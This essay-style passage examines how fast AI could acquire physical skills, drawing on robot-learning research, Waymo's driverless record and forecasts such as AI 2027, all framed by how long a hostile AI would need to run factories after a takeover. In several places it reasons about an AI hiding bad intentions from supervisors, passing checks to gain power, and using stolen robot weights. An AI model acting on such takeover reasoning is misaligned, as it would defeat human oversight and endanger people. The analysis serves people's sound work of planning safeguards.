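A month after *AI 2027* came out, the research organisation Forethought published a rough note on how quickly robots could multiply. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides the process into three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold, because workers would become about twice as productive, firms would be run about three times as well, and about twice as many people would do manual work.
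2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots in factories that need no people.
3. Machines on an atomic scale build almost anything, and their numbers could double in days or weeks.

Forethought expects this growth to start later than the rapid growth in AI's mental abilities. Mental work leaves plenty of records, such as documents and meeting notes, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Virtual tasks also avoid real-world frictions.

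Forethought also expects industry to grow more slowly at first. It estimates that AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI at once, but making millions of humanoid robots would take years even after someone had perfected the design.

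An AI might be superhuman at research for years while still depending on people for physical work. If people treated the automation of AI research as their warning, they would have those years to act.

To see how long the lag might be, Forethought estimates how quickly physical capital could reproduce itself with today's technology and unlimited AI labour to manage it. American manufacturing adds about half as much value in a year as its factories and machines are worth, so if it made nothing but more factories and machines, it could double them in about two years. AI management might cut that to a year or less. Growth should then speed up, because robots get cheaper to make with experience. Forethought expects between one and five doublings before the growth rate doubles.

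If the robot population first doubles in a year, and its growth rate doubles after every three doublings, as would happen if robots got cheaper at the same rate as goods in the economy as a whole, the population would grow eightfold in three years and 64-fold in four and a half. Assuming the world now makes half a million robots a year and production grows at the same pace, it would take nearly four years to reach a million a month, compared with about one year in *AI 2027*.

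Kokotajlo and colleagues get there faster by converting existing factories, as Shulman also proposed, at about five times America's wartime pace, which they call a reasonable guess. They also point out that Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons, so a factory can produce its own weight in less than a year. This comparison makes the factory look more capable than it is, because much of a car's weight arrives as steel, batteries and parts from other plants, and a car plant does not make the machines needed to equip another. Forethought's method counts only the value that manufacturers add, which avoids the first problem.

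The lag may also shorten because of Forethought's first stage, in which workers wear cameras and microphones so that AI can advise them in real time. The recordings would supply data on physical tasks, and a shortage of that data is one reason for the lag. An AI that behaved well through this stage could collect what it needed for the next one with everyone's approval. The years of lag would help people only if they had already decided that automated research was reason enough to act.

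### Reed's case that intelligence cannot grow in isolation

Tom Reed thinks the lag is deeper than Forethought suggests, and that it affects knowledge as well as machines. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research will not quickly produce an AI that is superhuman in every field. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An AI that improved itself in isolation, he argues, would get better at its own tests without getting better at the tasks they stand for. His argument has five steps:

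1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need to practise most things.
3. Learning more from each example would not help, because for most tasks there are no examples.
4. Simulation cannot fill the gap.
5. The data will therefore come only from deploying AI throughout the economy.

Reed supports the first step by pointing out that AI's abilities are uneven. Models passed the bar exam long before they could practise law, and developers now improve them with training exercises, each built around a single observed failure and taking an engineer about a week to make. If general ability carried over easily, companies would not need to build skills one at a time.

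The second and third steps depend on a distinction between describing a task and doing it. Software is unusual because the text of a program is the work itself, so a model that predicts code is practising the job. Most other jobs leave behind only written descriptions of the work. Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on articles about chess instead of on games. His argument here closely resembles Polanyi's, and it applies especially to physical know-how, since a welding manual only describes welding.

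Reed gives two reasons for the fourth step. He argues that researchers inside a data centre could not tell whether a simulated skill was improving without a real case to check it against. He also argues that some of the information does not exist until people act, because customers reveal what they want only by choosing.

The second reason is strong for business and politics but weaker for manual work, because welding doesn't depend on people's preferences and its physics is the same in every factory. Simulating a whole production line is harder. A simulation of TSMC's Arizona plant would have left out the impure gas from Linde unless somebody had thought to include it.

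Reed considers the objection that automated researchers might invent a perfect method of learning, then use it in the world to learn everything else within moments. He doubts that they could recognise such a method without testing it on varied real problems. They could still find a very good method through software and mathematics, which offer plenty of real problems. Much of his evidence is analogy, including his own failures at a board game he had planned for weeks, and he admits that parts of the argument are guesses.

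In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 becomes superintelligent in every field inside OpenBrain's data centres by the end of 2027. Reed names the scenario as one of his targets, and if he is right about transfer, this could not happen. He thinks that is great news, because companies would have to develop superintelligence slowly and expensively, in full view of their customers, so it could not take the world by surprise.

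A pessimist can accept Reed's premises and reach the opposite conclusion. If those premises are right, an AI could probably never plan a takeover without also knowing how to run a factory, because the practice that made it dangerous would also have taught it the trades. It would therefore have little physical know-how left to learn by the time anyone had reason to fear it.

Reed's conclusion also strengthens the opportunity and retention steps. To improve AI, companies would have to place it in every industry and get the data back. He expects they may take over whole industries one by one to do so, much as Cotra suggested for the chip supply chain. But he notes that firms with valuable data have more power than they realise, and could use that power to keep the data to themselves.

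Both sides can be right about different periods. Wide deployment would leave people little time after an AI became dangerous, but it would give them years beforehand, while the AI was weaker. Hiding bad intentions from real supervisors is presumably also a skill that takes practice, so if Reed's premises hold, an AI that was hostile from the start should make clumsy early attempts that people could catch. This would not protect against an AI whose aims changed later.

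### Learning from every copy at once

Patel, who interviewed Shulman, described a similar future in June 2025 but expected it to come suddenly. He argued that AI models could not replace office workers because they do not build up context on the job as a person does. He was therefore doubtful about the next few years but optimistic about the following decades. Once developers solve the problem, he expects AIs to spread through the economy, learning as they work, which may look like a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, quotes him adding that this could happen even without further progress in algorithms, because the AIs could pool what all their copies had learned.

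This is fleet learning applied to whole occupations, and it depends almost entirely on retention. Each additional copy should add less to the pool, because the thousandth AI in similar factories will see little that the others have missed. Pooling would also require customers to let their data leave the building.

### Deployment as a speed limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton made the broader case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work, which took nearly 40 years.

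Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress comes from a loop in which a working product produces experience that is used to improve it. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, ran through its loop in hours. Driverless cars have taken more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing. They add that organisations leave much of what they know unwritten, so AI may have to learn separately in each industry and sometimes in each firm. TSMC's secrecy fits this description. If they are right, retention and transfer are both weak, and Patel's pooled experience would stay divided among its owners.

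Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about AI being capable than about AI having power, and people can withhold power. They recommend controls that engineers already use, such as giving a system access only to what its job requires and stopping it automatically when it crosses a set limit. These controls would not depend on knowing what the AI wanted. A patient AI could still pass every check and earn a larger role each time, but on their timetable people would have decades to find this out.

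Their essay leaves out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. In *AI 2027*, governments open the special economic zones and remove the rules out of military fear. A speed limit that comes from regulation, legal liability and cautious customers could weaken quickly if governments believed they were about to lose a war.

Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which says the main disagreement is about self-improvement. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, in a loop that ends with models so capable that any list of things AI can't do becomes irrelevant.

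Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated a reply like this. They wrote that their argument would hold even if research on AI methods became arbitrarily fast, because methods still have to become products that people adopt. The reply succeeds only if ability gained in the laboratory carries over to work outside it, and the scenario needs the same assumption for Agent-5.

*Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts blog post that compares the two views, says the slow view rests on a prediction that there is no fast path to an AI general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and on people choosing to stay cautious. The post also gives the other side's answers, which are that AI might adapt itself to existing jobs, so firms would not need to reorganise first, and that reckless companies or countries might overtake careful ones. The choice to stay cautious is the weaker support, because governments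 can reverse it, whereas they can't change a fact about learning.

### How the forecasts have moved

When *AI 2027* came out, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of it arriving, were somewhat later. They added a note in November 2025 to clarify this. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027 in the story, was 2030.

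The forecasts first moved later. In July 2025 the team pushed back its median for the superhuman coder by a year and a half after changing its model. Two months later, Kokotajlo's median for general intelligence was 2029. He told Rodriguez that the improved model was the main reason for the later date. He also mentioned a METR study in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI help but believed they worked faster.

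In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the forecasts slightly earlier still, and the group said it had become somewhat more confident. Mid-2028 is a little over a year later than the similar milestone in the story.

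All of these dates are for software. If AI research speeds up while robots spread at the same pace, a superhuman AI will arrive in a world with fewer robots and less recorded practice, so it will have more left to learn. The 2026 forecasts therefore make the delay argument slightly stronger, but they also mean that people would sooner need a plan for using the delay.

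## Robot arms that improve from their own work: Physical Intelligence's π*0.6

The AIs in *AI 2027* learn from one another's work, but most commercial robots in 2026 don't even learn from their own. A robot can pack boxes for a year without getting better at it. Whether it gains a lasting ability from that work depends on what people do with the records.

### Why a working robot usually learns nothing

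The AI that controls a modern robot is a large file of numbers called weights. Developers adjust the weights during training and then freeze them. At work, a computer uses the weights to turn camera images into movements, but the robot's successes and failures don't change the weights.

A robot with frozen weights can still adapt a little during a job. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence, which wants to build one model that can control any robot, announced a memory system for tasks that take more than ten minutes. With such a memory, a robot might keep track of which shirts it has folded, but it wouldn't get better at folding.

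For the robot to improve permanently, someone has to save what it saw and did, mark which attempts succeeded, retrain the model on those records, and load the new weights. A company can skip any of this to save money or protect a customer's privacy.

### Recap, step by step

The clearest published account of this process is *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), by Physical Intelligence's own researchers. They describe a training method called Recap and apply it to a vision-language-action model. The model takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "make me an espresso", and outputs commands for the robot's joints and grippers, in this case 50 times a second.

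Most earlier robot models learned by copying people. Physical Intelligence's post for general readers, *π*0.6* (2025), explains a known weakness of this method. A robot that misplaces its gripper slightly ends up in a situation nobody demonstrated, where it is likely to make a bigger mistake, and the errors pile up. This makes it very hard to get a robot to succeed every time, even though getting it to succeed half the time is fairly easy.

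Recap adds practice to the copying:

1. The team starts with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot. It then trains this model further on demonstrations of one task.
2. The robot attempts the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. During some attempts an expert watches, takes over the controls when the robot goes wrong, and shows it how to recover.
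4. A second, smaller model learns from all these records to predict how far the robot is from finishing. Researchers call it a value function.
5. The value function's predictions give each action a score, called its advantage.
6. The team retrains the robot's model on good and bad actions alike, with a label showing which are which, and then asks it only for good ones.

The method uses a value function because the action that causes a failure may come long before the failure itself. In the company's example, a robot struggles to fit the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, into an espresso machine because it picked the portafilter up at the wrong angle.

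To train the value function, Amin and colleagues charge the robot one point for every time step, nothing for finishing successfully, and a large penalty for failing. The value *V* of a situation is then roughly minus the number of steps still to go. The advantage of an action compares the situation before it with the situation 50 steps later, which is about a second:

advantage = points over the next 50 steps + *V*(after) − *V*(before)

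Suppose that a robot folding a shirt has 1,000 steps to go and that a second later it has 930. Its advantage is −50 − 930 + 1,000 = 20, because it has done 70 steps' worth of work in 50. If it crumples the shirt instead and now has 1,200 steps to go, the advantage is −50 − 1,200 + 1,000 = −250. (The real system rescales these values to between −1 and 0, which doesn't affect the logic.)

Actions with an advantage above a set threshold get the label "positive". The team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts passed. For an easy laundry task that the robot did reliably but slowly, they set it so that only about 10% passed. Human corrections always counted as positive. Because the labels separate good actions from bad, the model can learn from its failures without copying them and can become better than the average of its training data.

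Each round of retraining starts from the original general model and uses all the records for that task so far. The team found that this stopped the model from drifting over several rounds. It also means that skill passes from one round to the next only through the records, so anything missing from them is lost. The peer-reviewed version, by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), reports that a round takes an average of about 200 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is $600, so computing costs would rarely be a reason not to train on recorded practice.

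### What the practice achieved

Amin and colleagues tested the method on laundry, coffee and cardboard boxes. They measured success rates and throughput (successes per hour), and compared the final models with versions that had learned from demonstrations but had not yet practised.

| Task and time limit | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts, 200 seconds | 600 attempts, no corrections | Throughput up by half, success above 90% |
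| Fold varied laundry (tested on a button-up shirt), 500 seconds | 450 attempts and 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved, success still below 90% |
| Make a double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 attempts and 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved, success above 90% |
| Fold, label and stack a box, 600 seconds | 1,200 attempts and 720 with corrections | Throughput fell after one round, then doubled in the second; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

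The team counted practice in attempts, but the time limits allow a rough conversion to hours. If every attempt ran to its limit, the 843 espresso attempts, at 200 seconds each, would take about 47 hours, and the 1,920 box attempts would take 320 hours. Amin and colleagues also write that the tasks last 5 to 15 minutes, which would put the espresso practice at 70 to 210 hours. A few robots could do this practice in days or weeks.

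The robot improved partly by learning from its own attempts. On the simple laundry task, a version trained only on demonstrations and corrections did worse than one that also learned from unaided attempts. In another test, the team chose a starting position from which the robot often folded a T-shirt wrongly. After two rounds of practice, it succeeded 97% of the time.

The π*0.6 paper is good evidence for the retention step. It comes from the company that sells the models, but it passed peer review at Robotics: Science and Systems, a leading conference, in July 2026. It provides little evidence about transfer, because the team tested each model in the setting where it had practised. The team also trained a separate specialist model for each task, so the coffee robot's practice did not improve the box robot.

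The company's post is less reliable than the papers. In the post, the company claims that practice more than doubled the success rate on espresso. But if failures only halved and the final success rate was above 90%, the starting rate must have been above 80%, which is too high to double. The company also describes an espresso run from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which is 18 hours, while the run lasted 13 hours according to the papers. The chocolate factory demonstration covered 59 boxes.

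People were still needed throughout to judge the attempts, correct mistakes and put things back in place for the next try. In sanctioned deployment people do this work willingly, so the need for them does not prevent learning. An AI that had turned on people would lose their help and would have to automate this work before it could keep learning the same way. Amin and colleagues list that automation among the things their system cannot yet do.

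### Learning from paying customers

Data from robots working for customers in 2026 also improved the general model. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two partner companies. Weave runs laundry-folding robots in a San Francisco laundromat, where remote staff step in when a fold goes wrong. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to the general model's training, missed grasps per load fell by 42% and interventions by 50%. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and one worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Adding Ultra's data raised the number of items its robots packed per hour. These company claims have not been peer reviewed, but they describe a model retaining skills gained in ordinary paid work.

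Ultra's business also pays for its robots' learning. When a robot gets stuck, a remote worker takes over so that the order goes out correctly, and the intervention becomes training data for the next model. Ultra would need those workers even if it weren't collecting data. It says it is scaling towards hundreds of deployments, so the data should grow with its sales.

This is fleet learning, and it could greatly shorten practice. A hundred robots would complete the 47 hours of espresso practice in about half an hour. The gain would be smaller if they all worked in identical kitchens, and people would still have to judge the attempts and reset the machines.

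Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026) describes one general model that folds laundry, makes espresso and builds boxes with the same success rates as the separate Recap specialists, and sometimes faster. The team trained it on records that the specialists had produced, labelled for speed and quality. If the result holds up, a company can replace several models with one and keep the skills they learned at work.

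The general model also folded laundry on a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had no laundry data for that robot. It succeeded as often as human operators who were using those arms for the first time but had an average of 375 hours' experience controlling robots remotely. When asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, the robot did only part of the job, but it did much better when someone talked it through each step. The team searched the training data and found only two of its own recordings with an air fryer, both of a robot closing one, along with some data from a public collection.

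Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, has one of the best-known factory deployments, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to the company's account in November 2025, its robots spent 11 months there, loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. They ran for about 1,250 hours in total, which a single robot working ten-hour weekday shifts could do in about six months. The lessons Figure emphasised were mostly about hardware. The forearm had failed more often than any other part, so its engineers redesigned the wrist electronics for the next robot. Much of the lasting knowledge from the deployment is in the robot's design and the engineers' heads, where an AI would not automatically have it.

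Generalist, another robotics company, relies less on robots that are already at work. In November 2025 it announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of object-handling data, which it gathered in homes, warehouses and workplaces using recording devices as well as robots. If this approach works, an AI could learn much of a trade from recordings of people before any robot took the job.

### The missing sense of touch

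Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, doubts that current methods will produce skilful hands. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he criticises companies that hope to teach robots by showing them videos of people at work. Video doesn't record what a human hand feels through its roughly 17,000 touch receptors. In one experiment he describes, a person with numbed fingertips could still see the match they were trying to light, but fumbled badly. He adds that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had spent decades finding good ways to capture and prepare that data, which nobody has done for touch.

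The Recap robots can tamp coffee and lock the portafilter into place without touch sensors. They have two-pronged grippers and rely on three cameras and the positions of their own joints and grippers. Practice evidently makes up for some of the missing sense of touch, perhaps because a gripper that stops closing early indicates that it is holding something. A clumsy grip is good enough for shirts and cardboard, but it may not be for replacing a part inside a chip-making machine, which is closer to the work that a self-sufficient AI would need to do.

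If Brooks is right, robots will need better hands and more time to learn, but they would still learn before people became alarmed. His strongest objection is to learning from video. A robot with good touch sensors that worked for a customer would collect the kind of data he says is missing, with everyone's approval.

### A gap of 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* in August 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Robots have no comparable body of training data.

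The figure is less forbidding than it sounds because robots can collect data in parallel. If a robot needed 100,000 years of experience, 10,000 robots working around the clock could collect it in ten years, and a million could collect it in about five weeks. Generalist's 270,000 hours come to 31 years, about one three-thousandth of the total. It is also unclear whether an hour of handling things teaches a robot as much as an hour of reading teaches a language model. The Recap specialists needed only days or weeks of practice on one task, although they started from a model already trained on tens of thousands of hours of data. Goldberg's gap matters most for a robot that can do anything. A hostile AI would need less than that but more than single-task specialists, because its robots would have to do each of the many jobs that keep power stations and factories running.

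Goldberg proposes to close the gap with conventional engineering. Designers would use physics, geometry and hand-written control software to make robots reliable enough to sell, and the robots' paid work would then supply the data for learning. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose parcel-sorting robots follow this plan, so he has a commercial interest in it. Weave and Ultra are doing something similar with learned models. Like Reed's argument about AI in general, the proposal puts most of the learning inside paid work, which supports the opportunity step but lengthens the timetable.

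Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a robot safety laboratory called Convergent Robotics, find the long timetable reassuring. They expect AI to gain many separate skills through use in the real world, rather than a superintelligent language model simply "solving" robotics, and they think this gives people a chance to choose what kind of physical AI they want. People could still lose that chance, because one of the dangers the three list is that as machines take over a process, people lose the practical understanding they would need to run or repair it. A factory that used the transition to train robots and laid off its technicians would be losing its own know-how. People might still notice the danger in time, but they would have fewer ways to respond.

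### Whose skill is it?

A robot's model, like a system trained only on TSMC's data, may have skills that a hostile AI lacks. That gap wouldn't exist in the simplest arrangement, where a single model would both reason and move the robot, and every warehouse shift could make that model more capable.

Physical Intelligence's models are far from this. π0.7 builds on Gemma 3, a four-billion-parameter language model that Google publishes for others to use, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. A smaller network attached to it generates the movements. The robots inherit general knowledge from the language model, but what they learn in a laundromat changes only Physical Intelligence's version of it. There is no reason to fear that a model of this size would plan a takeover. There is also a practical reason to keep it small,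 since the Recap model already takes 100 to 150 milliseconds to respond on an H100 and a much larger one would probably be slower.

This separation between skill and ambition may not last. Alt and colleagues describe the hypothesis that a system learns some mental abilities, such as an intuitive grasp of physics, more efficiently when it can act in the world. If that is true, the leading AI companies would have a reason to train their most capable models on robot data, and the same model could end up with both the skill and the ambition. But they also point out that robot models still need adapting to each task and each body, and that even models trained on large, varied datasets fail at unfamiliar tasks.

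A general AI could also give orders to a separate robot model, as it might to TSMC's systems. In the air fryer test, a person coached the robot through each step, and the team later used that coaching to train a planner that gave the instructions without help. A capable language model could presumably do the coaching. A foreman who cannot weld can direct welders in much the same way, though a human welder might refuse a suspicious job.

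Under this arrangement, the time available to respond depends on who can give orders to the robot model. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets other companies upload data, adapt its models and run them on its computers. A firm that runs the model centrally can cut off a suspicious customer at once. Alt and colleagues warn that robots already spread across warehouses, hospitals and homes are much harder to stop, because someone might have to visit each one. They add that part of the AI has to run with little delay, which favours putting it in or near the robot.

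Someone who stole the model could get around a central switch. The model that Recap started from has about five billion parameters, so at two bytes each it would take up about 10 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. Theft might not be necessary, since Physical Intelligence published the weights of its first general model in February 2025. That older model never had the Recap practice, but anyone with a suitable robot could train it further.

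The skill is also divided among rival companies. Figure and Generalist train their own models, and a hostile AI made by one of the big language-model companies would not inherit them. But small robot firms have less reason than TSMC to guard their records, because a shared model may work better for all of them, as it did for Weave. If such pooling continues, a few robot-model companies could hold robot work records from thousands of workplaces. That would leave fewer companies for a hostile AI to break into and for a government to watch.

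With the invented figures used earlier, about 5 of the 18 months of learning would remain if the hostile AI could use all of the retained skill. If it could use only a fifth, 18 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2), or about 15 months, would remain, so the result depends heavily on access. Robots acquire skill gradually, and people can follow their progress in success rates and sales, but a stolen password or a new contract can change access within hours.

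## Driverless cars: skill learned on public roads under licence

Driverless cars have practised on public roads under permits for more than 15 years, and the companies that run them must report their crashes. Outsiders can watch them practise more easily than they can watch a robot that folds shirts in a laundromat. Probably no other AI has such a long record of learning a physical skill in approved work.

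### Waymo from 2009 to late 2026

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 and turned it into a company, Waymo, in 2016. In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless ride service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. In February 2023, about 14 years after the project began, Waymo reported its first million miles with nobody at the wheel (Waymo, 2023).

Waymo's cars then added miles much faster. Their total reached 22.2 million by June 2024, according to The Verge, and 127 million by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo's safety page, which covers five cities, lists 271.3 million by June 2026. The cars drove about 50 million of those miles in the last three months, so they now drive a million miles in less than two days.

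Waymo began driverless service in three more cities in September 2026. Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, puts the total at 14, while other counts range from 13 to 15. Waymo does not publish its exact fleet size. Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites Bloomberg estimates that include more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*, citing Semafor, puts the whole fleet at about 4,000 cars in October. Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about two months, and 20,000 a year later.

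### How the cars learn

Waymo's engineers train and test each new version of the software on recordings from the cars, much as Physical Intelligence does with its robot arms.

Driverless cars rely more on simulation than the arms did. If a cyclist swerves in front of a car, engineers can replay the recording with newer software to see whether the car would brake sooner. They can also make the cyclist come faster or from behind a parked van, creating hundreds of situations that no car has met. Software that passes goes to test drivers and then to the fleet, and engineers use the fleet's new recordings to find where the simulation was wrong.

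Reed objected that researchers in a data centre have no real cases to check a simulation against. Waymo has plenty from its cars on the road, which fits his view that the useful data comes from deployment. With real cases to check against, a small amount of real driving can support a great deal of simulated practice, so miles on the road understate how much the system has practised.

Tesla has far more road data than Waymo but has made less progress towards a driverless service. Its customers have driven billions of miles with its driver-assistance software switched on, and the company trains on recordings from their cars. But a person had to supervise those miles, and Tesla didn't start a robotaxi service until June 2025, when it launched a small one in Austin with an employee in each car. By then Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week. The comparison is imperfect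 because Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Still, it is evidence against the idea that fleet learning turns experience into skill at a fixed rate.

### The long step from 99% to 99.99%

Lee uses Waymo as evidence that physical deployment is slow. In his debate with Cotra, he recalled that ten years earlier Waymo's software had handled 99% of cases correctly. People tried to extrapolate to 99.99%, but nobody could predict how long that would take. Reaching 99.99% requires making failures a hundred times rarer, and the remaining failures are likely to be increasingly unusual.

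Part of the delay came from the difficulty of proving that the cars were safe. On the roads where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles. If a company's cars have a true rate of *r* such crashes per million miles, the probability that they have none in *n* million miles is *e* raised to the power −*r* × *n*, which falls to 5% when *r* × *n* is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have fewer of these crashes than human drivers, the company would therefore need 3 / 0.21, or about 14 million miles, without one. Waymo had reported only 7.1 million driverless miles by December 2023, so even a perfect record could not have shown this. Its fleet now covers 14 million miles in under four weeks.

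A hostile AI would not have to prove to a regulator that its trucks were safe. If it wanted trucks to supply its factories after people were gone, it could use a system that crashed more often than the public would tolerate, on roads with no pedestrians. Losing trucks would still matter to it, but it could accept some losses if it could build more. Waymo's timetable therefore overstates how long an AI would need to learn to drive well enough for its own purposes. The timetable may be a better guide to how long an AI would need to learn work where a mistake ruins something it cannot replace, such as a chip-making machine.

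Lee's other example is Starship, which makes sidewalk delivery robots. About six years before the debate, he saw them at George Mason University and described them as boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are not everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he doubts that they were waiting for a technical breakthrough. He suspects a mixture of repair costs, the labour of looking after the robots and thin profits.

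If he is right, Starship's robots had the skill years before they were common. That supports the delay argument for machines, but not the claim that missing know-how would hold an AI back. An AI that inherited the skill could add robots whether or not they made a profit.

Cotra thinks software was the main obstacle for driverless cars and is the main one for humanoid robots. Waymo's recent growth fits her view. According to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the company added that area within a week in October 2026. Car production was never the limit, since at Shulman's figure of 60 million vehicles a year, the world's car makers build 20,000 in about three hours.

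Lee could reply that the growth still falls short of the company's hopes. In its *2025 year in review* (2025), Waymo said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but in September it was giving a little over half that. The service also still depends on staff who remotely help cars in trouble and on depot workers who charge and repair them. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California. That is bad for business, although the cars still collect recordings when empty.

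### A new city, snow and a new car

Driving in traffic requires what Collins called collective knowledge. If Waymo's cars had to learn it from scratch in each city, they should do worse in cities where they have driven less. Figures from Waymo's safety page and The Verge's article allow a rough check of this.

| City | Driverless miles by June 2024 | Driverless miles by June 2026 | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers |
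|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 15.4 million | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 5.9 million | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 855,000 | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 14,000 | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | none reported | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Waymo's crash rate in Austin is about the same as in Phoenix, where its cars have driven four times as far. Its rate varies less than twofold between cities, compared with more than threefold for human drivers. Atlanta's figure comes from only about seven crashes, so chance could easily have doubled or halved it. But nothing in the table suggests that the cars have to relearn driving in each city.

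Crashes at junctions support the same conclusion. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance would have had 404 injury-causing collisions between vehicles at junctions, and its cars had 15. The gain was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. In many of these, a human driver presumably hit the Waymo. The cars may still brake when people don't expect it, which would be a gap in collective knowledge, but the figures can't show whether they do.

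The crash rates leave out the preparation Waymo does before it decides that a city is ready. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that people first drive the cars around a new city to map it, and specialists then test them before the public can ride. Preparation time is probably the better measure of what the system has to relearn, and it is getting shorter. Waymo announced its move to Tampa in November 2025 and opened the service there on 1 September 2026, a little over nine months later, according to the posts that Herger (2026) links in *4 Million Trips Per Month*. Near Phoenix, about three years passed between the first tests without anyone at the wheel and the public launch.

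Snow is a harder test, because it covers lane markings, interferes with sensors and changes how far a car slides. None of the five cities in the table gets much snow. Denver, where Waymo opened in September 2026, and Toronto, where it plans to start in 2028, both do. Until Waymo publishes crash rates for a winter in Denver, outsiders can't tell how much of the cars' skill carries over to snow.

Waymo is also changing its vehicles. Its Ojai vans, built by the Chinese company Zeekr, have appeared in three cities, and Hyundai is due to supply tens of thousands of cars based on its Ioniq 5. Each new vehicle differs in weight, brakes and sensor placement, so engineers have to adapt and retest the software. Waymo doesn't report crashes by vehicle type on its safety page, so its figures can't be used to tell whether any driving skill was lost in the move to a new vehicle.

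So far, the skill has transferred only from driving to driving. Cotra points out that driverless cars are more general than the factory robots of the last century but can only drive. The skill would help a hostile AI move materials, but as Lee noted in the debate, someone still has to unload a driverless truck. Ownership is less of a barrier to transfer here than at TSMC, because Alphabet owns Waymo and also develops Gemini, one of the most capable general AI models. In 2024 Waymo's researchers described an experimental driving system built on Gemini. The general model helped with driving in that project, but driving experience was not fed back into the general model, and Alphabet will decide whether it ever is.

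### What outsiders can see

In California, a company needs permission from one state agency to run cars without a driver and from another, the Public Utilities Commission, to carry passengers. Hubbard uses the commission's published ride data to report that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026. Other states have generally required less.

Since 2021 a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The reporting threshold is so low that in 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by more than one mile an hour.

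Waymo's researchers compare these reports with police records and have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. They find 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries, or about three crashes against an expected 58. Waymo chooses the comparison, but others can check it because it uses public reports and the company's list of crashes can be downloaded. Waymo raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

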